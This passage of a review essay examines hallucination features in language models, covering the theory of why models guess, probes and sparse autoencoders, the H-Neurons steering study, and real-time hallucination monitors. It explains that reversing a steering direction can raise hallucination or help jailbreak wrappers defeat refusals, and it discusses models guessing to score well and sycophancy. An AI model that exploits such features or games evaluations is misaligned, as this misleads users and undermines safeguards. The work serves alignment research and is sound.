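# Whether features linked to hallucination in language models can serve both alignment and adversarial attack

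## Hallucination, internal features and how features are changed

Hallucination in a language model is plausible output that is false or unsupported by the facts or by the text a user supplies. Examples include wrong dates, titles of books that do not exist, and summaries that add things missing from the original. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, and this procedure does not check whether the result is true. Researchers have found quantities inside the models that correlate with hallucination, and in some experiments changing these quantities changed what the model wrote. Developers could use such findings to make models more honest, but attackers could also use them to make models less honest.

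In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Invented answers and misapplied knowledge

Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for this strict definition, which excludes wrong answers such as "I am not sure, but maybe 3 July", because readers can tell from the hedge that the answer may be wrong, which they cannot do when the error is stated confidently.

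Some confident errors, such as DeepSeek's birthdays, look like pure invention. Others concern facts that the model does hold. Kim and colleagues illustrate these with an example from psychology: when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. To tell the two kinds of error apart, Kim and colleagues repeat the question with other wordings, other instructions and different settings for how randomly the model picks its words, without ever adding a hint. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and no answer expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. About ten rewordings give nearly the same labels as thirty. They acknowledge that nobody can verify from outside what knowledge a model holds. One more rewording might have brought out the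 right answer, so the count of confabulations is an upper bound on the knowledge that is out of reach. *HACK* (2025) draws a similar line between hallucinations without the relevant knowledge and hallucinations despite it, and reports both in several models.

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) argues that changing a model's internals may bring out the right answer if the model has learned it, but that a model that has not learned the answer needs outside information or more training. An internal change cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned. At best, it can make the model answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a date.

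*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal states could distinguish moderately well between errors due to ignorance, errors made despite knowing the answer, and correct answers. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods and found that internal signals were more informative about confabulations than anything in the output, but that the methods corrected confabulations least often. Internal signals may therefore be most useful for detecting the errors that are hardest to correct.

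How often current models hallucinate depends heavily on the test. Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model that newer ones have since replaced, gave 12.1% wrong answers on a deliberately hard set of factual questions in 12 languages, according to the summary of Anthropic's own report in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. *All evaluations*, from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2025) defined this rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, which are replies that decline to answer for lack of knowledge. So when Argon failed to give the right answer, it nearly always abstained. The same evaluator also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which adds credit for right answers and subtracts it for wrong ones. Carbon came first on that score with 54,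 despite its higher hallucination rate than Argon's, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to two stages of development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Suppose that every sentence in that text is true. The model will still produce falsehoods, they show, because producing valid statements is in a sense harder than recognising them. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of statements that this classifier mislabels in a test set made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. The model's own rate of false output then satisfies

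err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. Both corrections are small for facts such as birthdays, because each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Spelling errors become rare because spelling follows patterns that the classifier learns, but birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, the theory puts the minimum hallucination rate at roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

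Later training teaches the model to abstain to some extent, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing is the best policy however small the chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite giving far more wrong answers.

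As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for instance, an error loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this kind of marking on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the rule stated in the question. When errors lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored.

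Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and abstains on all others. The disagreement is largely about whether abstaining counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues' position seems more useful in practice, since a reader can act on "I don't know".

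All of this concerns model outputs, but it also suggests something to look for inside the model. If scoring pushes models to guess, a model may carry an internal signal that an answer is doubtful and still state the answer without hedging. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points to evidence of such signals: larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

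### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a given layer. They change with the text, whereas the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while the model runs.

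Each layer contains a feed-forward network made up of neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a number a, called its activation, and adds a · w to the layer's output, where w is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. Some neurons respond to something a person can name, but many respond to several unrelated things, which is partly why researchers also work with directions. A direction is a vector v in the space of activations along which some property grows or shrinks. According to *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), models often represent properties such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as directions. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

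"Feature" is a general term for a neuron, a set of neurons or a direction whose activity correlates with something we can name. A hallucination feature is one whose activity predicts hallucination or changes how often it occurs. A feature can predict hallucination without causing it, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

One of the two main tools researchers use to find features is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the output. A probe usually computes a weighted sum of the activations, w · x + b, and converts it into a probability, such as the probability that the answer is false. Researchers often report its quality as an AUROC score, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Training a probe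 requires labeled examples, so somebody must first decide which answers are hallucinations. Because people disagree on the definition, what the probe learns to detect depends on the definition used for the labels.

The other tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a few active features out of a large learned set:

z = TopK(Wₑᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

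The list z has many more entries than x, but TopK sets all except the k largest to zero. The second step uses the remaining entries to compute x̂, an approximation of the original activations. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent a narrow concept, such as "Python programming" or "mathematical reasoning", two examples given by Korznikov and colleagues. Each entry has its own column in the matrix W_d, and that column is a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers still have to work out what each entry represents, usually by looking at the texts on which it is active.

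### Two ways of changing a feature

Steering means changing activations while the model runs, without retraining it. One operation adds a scaled vector:

x → x + αv

The vector v is the feature's direction, with length 1, and the number α sets how far to push and which way. Korznikov and colleagues add the vector at one chosen layer, for the tokens of the prompt and of the answer alike, and set α between a quarter and twice the average length of the activation vectors at that layer. The other operation multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor s:

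a → s · a

A scaling factor of 0 silences a neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged and anything above 1 amplifies it. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used factors from 0 to 3 on a small set of neurons that predict hallucination.

Multiplying a neuron's activation a by s adds (s − 1) · a · w to the layer's output, so scaling a neuron and adding a vector both shift the output along a fixed direction. They differ in how much they shift it. An added vector has the same size for every token, whether or not the feature was active there, while the shift from multiplication is zero where the neuron is inactive and largest where it is strongly active.

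A small example with two numbers in place of thousands shows why steering can serve opposite purposes. Take an activation x = (0.5, 2.0) and a hallucination direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The amount of the feature present in x is the projection of x on v:

x · v = 0.5 × 0.6 + 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.9

Subtracting 1.9v gives (−0.64, 0.48), whose projection on v is 0, and adding 1.9v gives (1.64, 3.52), whose projection is 3.8. The first edit removes the feature and the second doubles it, though they differ only in the sign of α. Anyone who computes v to suppress hallucination can therefore also use it to try to increase hallucination.

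The arithmetic is exact, but its effects on behaviour need not be symmetrical, because later layers process the altered vector nonlinearly. A push that is too large in either direction can make the model produce nonsense. The change also shifts any other property whose direction is not at right angles to v. Suppose another property lies along the direction (1, 0). Its projection starts at 0.5, and subtracting 1.9v moves it to −0.64. Similarly, if a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests lies along a direction that is not at right angles to its hallucination direction, correcting hallucination will also change that tendency.

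### What counts as alignment, and what an adversary wants

In the context of hallucination features, alignment with human values means being honest (including about uncertainty), refusing requests that would cause serious harm, and not flattering the user, for example by dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects. OpenAI includes honesty in its guidelines for its models and ranks admitting uncertainty above confidently giving information that may be wrong. Refusal here means the trained behaviour of declining harmful requests. A model that refuses may have the information requested, unlike one that abstains, which withholds an answer because it lacks the information.

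Reducing hallucination covers only part of alignment, because a harmful answer can be accurate, as a correct recipe for a poison is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Answering every factual question correctly would not change that result. The two problems may still be connected. Gao and colleagues propose that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, the tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. On this view, a model that invents a birthday or provides harmful instructions is in both cases giving the user what they asked for when it should not.

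An adversary may want false output, for instance from a model that other people rely on for medical or political information. Or they may want harmful compliance, where a model helps with something it was trained to refuse. Any method of getting harmful compliance is a jailbreak, and researchers usually measure its strength by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. The two aims can conflict, because someone who wants working instructions for a weapon has little use for a model that makes things up. Using steering for either aim requires access to the model's activations, which anyone can have with an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, inspect and alter.

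The hopeful view is that hallucination features let developers correct a model precisely and with little effort. If over-compliance underlies hallucination, turning down one small set of features might also reduce flattery and harmful compliance. Critics answer that attackers can turn the same features up. Some also suspect that even well-meant correction does damage, because truthfulness and refusal may depend on overlapping parts of the model. A more sceptical view is that many of these features only mark hallucination rather than cause it, in which case neither developers nor attackers would gain much by changing them. Another objection is that an adversary who can reach a model's activations probably has easier ways to remove its safeguards, so publishing a hallucination feature would add little danger.

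## The study that linked hallucination neurons to over-compliance

Supporters and critics of changing hallucination features both use the H-Neurons study, which Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University published in December 2025, as evidence. The researchers looked for a small set of neurons that predicts hallucination in each of six open-weight models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They scaled those neurons up and down to see how behaviour changed, and checked whether the neurons existed before the model learned to follow instructions.

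### Reliably right and reliably wrong answers

Gao and colleagues identified the neurons using TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so a single wrong answer may be due to chance. The researchers therefore drew ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Replies such as "I don't know" did not count as wrong answers. This left 1,000 always-right and 1,000 always-wrong cases.

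The filter removes a lot of noise, but it also affects how the neurons can be interpreted. Questions a model always gets right are probably more often about well-known subjects than questions it always gets wrong, so a classifier trained on the two groups could partly learn to recognise unfamiliar subjects. The wrong answers also mix the two kinds of error that Kim and colleagues distinguish. All ten attempts used the same wording, and rephrasing some of the questions might have brought out the right answer.

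Most words in an answer cannot be false. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the error is the last word. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark the words in each response that state the factual claim, and they analysed these answer tokens separately from the rest.

### Measuring what a neuron contributes

A neuron with a large activation can still have little influence, because what it adds to the layer's output is the activation a times the neuron's fixed vector w, and w may be short. Gao and colleagues therefore measure the length of the added vector relative to the length of the layer's whole output. For neuron j at token t, with h standing for the sum of what all the neurons in the layer add, the score is

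CETT(j, t) = ‖a_j · w_j‖ / ‖h‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which add (0.3, 0.4), (2, 0) and (0.7, 3.6). The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. The first neuron's vector has length 0.5, so its score is 0.1.

The score is only loosely the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron, as Gao and colleagues describe it. The other two neurons in the example score 0.4 and about 0.73, so the three scores add up to more than 1. This happens because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel. The score also leaves out the direction of a neuron's contribution and what later layers do with it. A neuron with a high score therefore adds a lot at that point in the network but may not change the answer.

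The abbreviation stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", a name that reflects the measure's original use. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) wanted to save computation by skipping neurons that add almost nothing. To measure the error this would cause, they summed the outputs of all neurons below a size threshold and divided the length of that sum by the length of the layer's output. In LLaMA-2 7B, an older open model, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a score of just 0.2 and lowered performance on standard tests by about 1%. Gao and colleagues use the same ratio but put a single neuron's output in the numerator, so the name no longer describes what they measure.

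For every response they then averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens, and separately over all the other tokens.

### Choosing the neurons

Each response thus yields two lists of numbers, one for its answer tokens and one for the remaining tokens, and each list has one entry per neuron. Gao and colleagues gave the label 1 only to the answer-token lists of hallucinated responses. Everything else got the label 0, including the answer tokens of correct responses and the non-answer tokens of both kinds. With 2,000 responses, that makes 1,000 positive examples against 3,000 negative ones. A neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact, or whenever it writes a sentence, does not help to separate the two classes. (The formula for the labels in the paper has correct and hallucinated answers the other way round. It looks like a slip, since the surrounding explanation and the later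 experiments make sense only if 1 means hallucination.)

A logistic regression then learns one weight for each neuron. If x is a list of scores and θ the list of weights, the predicted probability of hallucination is p = σ(θ · x), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ · ‖θ‖₁

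The sum runs over the training examples, y is the label, and this part is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The last term is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the first part by more than it increases the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 34 layers of 10,240 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, or 348,160 in all. Without a restriction like this, many different sets of weights would fit the mere 4,000 examples equally well.

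The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a larger contribution from one of them raises the classifier's predicted probability of a hallucination. In Gemma-3-4B they make up 0.10 per thousand (0.01%) of all neurons, or about 35. The study's abstract gives the figure as less than 0.1%, an upper limit that covers all six models and would allow up to 348 neurons in this one.

The value of λ determines how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues tried several values and chose the one that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on unseen examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They added the second criterion to exclude neurons that the model needs for language in general. A good TriviaQA score under suppression is therefore partly a product of the selection, so it is not independent evidence that suppression is harmless.

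The L1 penalty may also make the choice of neurons close to arbitrary when several behave almost alike, because the classifier can do equally well with any one of them. Gao and colleagues checked whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on another. In their re-test, Cavus and colleagues point out that the original study did not check whether training on another dataset would have selected the same neurons.

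### How well the neurons predict hallucination

Gao and colleagues made the task harder for the evaluation. They sampled only one response per question, so questions that a model answers inconsistently could now appear, and they gave the classifier only the answer tokens. Each test set had equal numbers of correct and hallucinated responses, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. They tested on TriviaQA, NQ-Open (open-domain questions from the web), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and questions about entities that do not exist. Their baseline was classifiers built on randomly chosen neurons.

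The H-Neurons generally did better than the random ones, including on subjects absent from the training data. Cavus and colleagues report original accuracy gaps of about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open, for a model family other than Gemma. The gap was no smaller on biomedical questions than on trivia, even though the classifier had learned only from trivia. This makes it unlikely that the neurons merely respond to particular topics in the training questions.

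The one clear failure was the Llama-3.1-8B classifier's accuracy on invented entities, which was only 43.1%, below its random-neuron baseline. Invented entities are arguably the purest test of the claim. A model cannot have learned anything about them, so any specific answer it gives is made up, and a general signal of hallucination should appear there if anywhere. The other results support a signal that usually carries over from one kind of question to another, but a developer would still need to check it in a new model or setting before relying on it.

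A gap of 11 to 15 points also doesn't establish how much of the relevant information these neurons carry. They clearly carry some, but the rest of the network may carry as much or more, and comparing them with random neurons cannot determine whether it does.

### Four tests of compliance

To test whether the H-Neurons affect the model's behavior or only predict hallucinations, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running.

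They also worked out what this does to the CETT score. Multiplying neuron j's activation by s changes the score to

s · ‖a_j · w_j‖ / ‖h + (s − 1) · a_j · w_j‖

In a layer with thousands of neurons, a single one hardly affects the length of the total, so the denominator stays close to ‖h‖ and the new score is roughly s times the old one. The approximation is worse in a tiny layer, such as the three-neuron example, where doubling the first neuron raises its score from 0.1 to about 0.18 instead of 0.2. For real models, the factor is a fair measure of how much the neuron adds to its layer, but behaviour may not necessarily change in the same proportion.

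Gao and colleagues hypothesized that the neurons drive over-compliance in general, and that hallucination is one case of it. If so, scaling the neurons should change more than the answers to trivia questions. They chose four tests and scored each with a compliance rate, the share of cases in which the model goes along with whatever the prompt pushes it towards.

FalseQA, introduced in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), consists of questions with a false premise, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" The paper reports that language models can recognize such a premise as false when it stands alone, yet fail to handle questions built on it. This makes FalseQA a good fit for the hypothesis, because the model has the knowledge it needs to object. The hallucination-neuron study counted a response as compliant if it answered the question without correcting the premise, and used GPT-4o as the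 judge.

To test compliance with misleading context, Gao and colleagues used the part of the FaithEval benchmark in which the prompt contains fabricated information. A model complies if it picks the answer that follows from the fabricated text over the one that matches its own knowledge.

The sycophancy test asks the model a question from one of five existing sets, which range from trivia to mathematics. After the model answers, the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asks for a final answer. The compliance rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

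The last test gave the model 390 harmful requests in 13 categories, each wrapped in text written to get past safety training. GPT-4o flagged every response that provided harmful information. In this test, the compliance rate is the attack success rate.

### What scaling the neurons did

Amplifying the H-Neurons generally raised the compliance rate on all four tests, and suppressing them lowered it. Smaller models reacted more strongly, with a slope of compliance rate against scaling factor of 3.03, compared with 2.40 for larger models. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, raising the factor from 0 to 3 would raise compliance by about 9 points in smaller models and 7 in larger ones. Effects of that size would be useful to a developer or an attacker but would leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged.

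A slope also does not show the shape of the curve, and some of the curves were not monotonic. Over part of the range, turning the neurons up made the model less compliant, or turning them down made it more compliant. Because the direction of the effect is not guaranteed, anyone who wanted a particular result from a particular model would have to measure it.

The joint rise on all four tests suggests some shared tendency more than general damage to the model from amplifying the neurons, though damage may explain part of what happens at the highest factors. A damaged model might correct fewer false premises and change correct answers to wrong ones at random. The sycophancy score cannot separate such random changes from deference, because it counts only changes from right to wrong. Damage fits the other two results less well. To comply on the misleading-context test, the model has to read the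 fabricated text and choose the option that matches it, which a confused model should do less often. Incoherent replies to harmful requests would also be unlikely to count as harmful information.

In the harmful-request test, every request came with a text designed to defeat safety training, so the experiment measured how much the neurons help or hinder a jailbreak attempt. It did not test whether amplification alone makes a model answer a plainly worded harmful request. The score also depends on whether a response contains harmful information, not whether that information is correct. Because the neurons were selected for predicting false statements, an amplified model might comply more often but give less usable answers.

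### When following the prompt is the right thing to do

The misleading-context test is unusual among the four because it comes from a benchmark that treats compliance as the correct behaviour. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests models that answer from supplied documents, and it counts a response that departs from the supplied text as a hallucination. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing model safety, also uses this benchmark and gives a model credit for strictly following the counterfactual text, even where the text contradicts common sense. The rise in over-compliance that Gao and colleagues record would therefore appear on *aiXamine* as an improvement.

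The definition of hallucination matters in practice. A company may want its assistant to answer from this month's price list even though the model learned last year's prices in training. If hallucination includes output unsupported by the user's text, suppressing H-Neurons would reduce one form of hallucination and increase another. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can likewise make them less faithful to the context.

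Lower compliance is clearly desirable on the false-premise, sycophancy and harmful-request tests. On the misleading-context test, its value depends on whether the text or the model's memory is more trustworthy, which the model often cannot determine.

### Evidence that the neurons predate instruction tuning

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good replies. If H-Neurons appeared only during instruction tuning, developers might be able to avoid them by changing that stage. Gao and colleagues argue on two grounds that the neurons form earlier, during pretraining.

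In the first analysis, the researchers applied the classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models without retraining. Since a base model may not answer a question, they ended each prompt with a cue for an answer and cut the output at the first line break. Tuning tends to change the overall size of activations, which makes a fixed cut-off between "hallucination" and "no hallucination" unreliable, so they reported AUROC, which needs no cut-off. The scores were well above chance for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and they exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

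The second analysis compared the neurons' weights before and after tuning. For each neuron, Gao and colleagues took the vector of weights through which it reads its input and the vector through which it writes its output, and computed for both

Δ = 1 − cos(w_base, w_tuned)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a neuron that tuning did not change has a Δ of 0. The researchers put the two values on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all neurons from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least changed. A random set of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5. In Mistral-Small the H-Neurons averaged about 0.97, so tuning had barely changed them compared with the rest of the network. For the Gemma and Llama models the averages were above 0.58, with P below 0.001.

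The transfer of the classifiers is stronger evidence than the comparison of weights. An average of 0.97 is striking, but one only a little above 0.58 means that the H-Neurons changed slightly less than typical neurons, and a small P value shows only that the difference is unlikely to be chance. A neuron's role may also change even if its weights don't, because tuning alters the layers before and after it. The transfer of the classifiers shows that a signal of hallucination exists in the base model. It does not show that the signal already drives over-compliance there, and it is hard to say what complying with a request would mean for a model not yet trained to follow requests.

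Research on sycophancy suggests that at least part of the behaviour arises after pretraining. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots and found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches their own views. Both people and the models that stand in for them during training sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Both findings can hold if the neurons form in pretraining and later training rewards the model for relying on them. In that case, knowing when the neurons form would do little to help developers decide which stage of training to fix.

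Gao and colleagues attribute the neurons' early origin to pretraining, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. They say Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining makes hallucination inevitable. This is an overstatement, because Kalai and colleagues hold that a model can abstain.

### Over-compliance as a common cause

Gao and colleagues propose that an H-Neuron pushes the model to comply with the prompt, rather than encoding falsehood as such. The same push that makes the model invent a birthday would also lead it to answer a question about how many eyes the sun has, give up a correct answer when the user objects, and carry out a harmful instruction.

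The classifier's training data consisted of trivia questions and had no category of harmful requests, yet scaling the neurons it identified changed how often models complied with such requests. If the over-compliance interpretation is right, a developer who suppresses a few dozen neurons to stop a model from inventing dates may also make it harder to jailbreak, and an attacker could use only trivia questions to find neurons that weaken its refusals.

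The step from hallucination to compliance is the least secure part of the argument. Someone who asks for a birthday wants the right date, and most people would prefer "I don't know" to a wrong one. An invented date complies only if we read the request as a demand for any answer at all. Gao and colleagues support that reading by pointing out that models often guess to score better on accuracy tests, which they regard as over-compliance with the task's requirements. But guessing to earn points and yielding to a user's pressure could be separate behaviors that share some neurons. None of the four tests distinguishes between these explanations. The sycophancy test draws partly on TriviaQA, but it measures only whether the model abandons a correct first answer, not how often it invents an answer. Gao and colleagues tested the neurons' effect on compliance directly by intervening on them, but their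 evidence for the link to ordinary hallucination is mainly that the neurons predict it.

The researchers are cautious about practical use. They think the neurons could support better detectors, including ones that flag which words in a long answer are likely to be false, and that editing neurons could become a more direct remedy than retraining. But they warn that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, because the model must also remain helpful. They leave the design of a method that does both to later research.

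## How hallucination features could align models while they run

Developers can use a hallucination feature in a running model in two ways. They can read it and have the system react when it indicates a likely error, or they can change it to alter what the model writes. Supporters like both approaches because they need little computation and use information the model has already computed. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) also argues that training on human approval rewards a model for pleasing annotators, which could make some form of deception its best strategy. The paper's own method needs a few hundred examples of true and false answers and doesn't depend on whether people like them.

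### Flagging invented names and dates as they appear

Checking a long answer against outside sources is slow, because a single sentence may contain tens of claims and each may need several searches. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes that score every token as the model produces it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because a system can judge an entity as soon as it appears, while a claim often becomes clear only at the end of the sentence.

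To get training labels, the researchers had models write long answers to thousands of factual prompts. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to look up the entities in each answer and marked them as supported or unsupported. Entities it could not verify counted as hallucinated. The labels contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 mistakes in text based on Wikipedia, the procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

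The simpler of their two probes is linear and reads the activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. It gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error may be in only some of them, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". The second probe is trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights that make the signal easier to read.

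The researchers compared both with semantic entropy, a method that samples ten alternative continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. The AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested, were:

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
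| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The training data included no medical or mathematical questions. The result on mathematics is more surprising because a wrong calculation contains no invented name or date. This result suggests that the probes detect errors more generally. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe kept its lead on long answers but did slightly worse than the best uncertainty measure on trivia and mathematics.

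Asking the model whether it has hallucinated works much less well on long texts. When Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence back to the model and asked whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Fine-tuning the models for this task helped only marginally. The activations therefore carry information about errors that the model's answers do not reliably reveal, which is perhaps the best reason to examine them.

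Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Gao and colleagues selected the H-Neurons using trivia alone, so someone who wants to monitor medical consultations or legal analyses would probably have to select the neurons again using longer texts.

A probe trained on one model also detects hallucinations in other models' text, typically scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text. A company could therefore use an open model to monitor a closed one, although the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the monitoring model lacked the knowledge to recognise some correct facts. The monitoring model did not write the text, so part of what the probe detects must be how plausible the text is given that model's knowledge, rather than the model's uncertainty about its own writing.

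*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks detect nonlinear patterns that linear probes miss. But any probe that looks for invented entities will have trouble with false connections between real ones, such as a sentence that wrongly blames a real senator for the failure of a real treaty.

### What a system can do with the flag

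On long answers, the best probes catch about 70% of hallucinated entities if developers accept false alarms on 10% of the real ones. In an answer with 40 real entities and 10 hallucinated ones, such a probe would flag about seven of the hallucinated ones and four of the real ones. Whether this is accurate enough depends on how the system responds to a flag.

If the system highlights the flagged words, the reader has 11 things to check instead of 50, but three fabrications may look more trustworthy because they are unmarked. If it looks up the flagged entities, a false alarm only causes an unnecessary search. Abstaining is the most drastic response, because a false alarm then deprives the user of a correct answer.

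Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Their system stopped Llama-3.3-70B and replied "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. The share of questions the model attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 100 questions, that works out to about 9 wrong answers instead of 55, and about 10 right answers instead of 21. In the four other models, accuracy on attempted questions at least doubled, while attempts fell by about three-quarters or more.

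Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. Under the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, with one point deducted for each error, Llama would score about −34 per 100 questions without the monitor and about 0 with it. With three points deducted, the monitored model would score about −19, worse than a program that always replied "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues consider losing half the correct answers impractical where users expect both accuracy and help.

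Reading the features need not damage the model. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, but the adapters alter it. Without a penalty for departing from the original model's output, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, accuracy recovered to 71.2% and the AUROC stayed at 0.89. The main drawback of a monitor is therefore what the system does in response to false alarms, and developers can change how often those occur by moving the threshold.

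### How a model registers that it knows a name

A probe can work without anyone understanding why. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind one common type of hallucination, in which a model answers a question about something it never learned about. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

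They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at the last token of each name. For every SAE feature they computed a separation score,

s = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the share of known entities on which the feature is active and f_unknown the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. To avoid picking a feature that merely recognises athletes, they took the one whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, and did the same in reverse for unknown entities.

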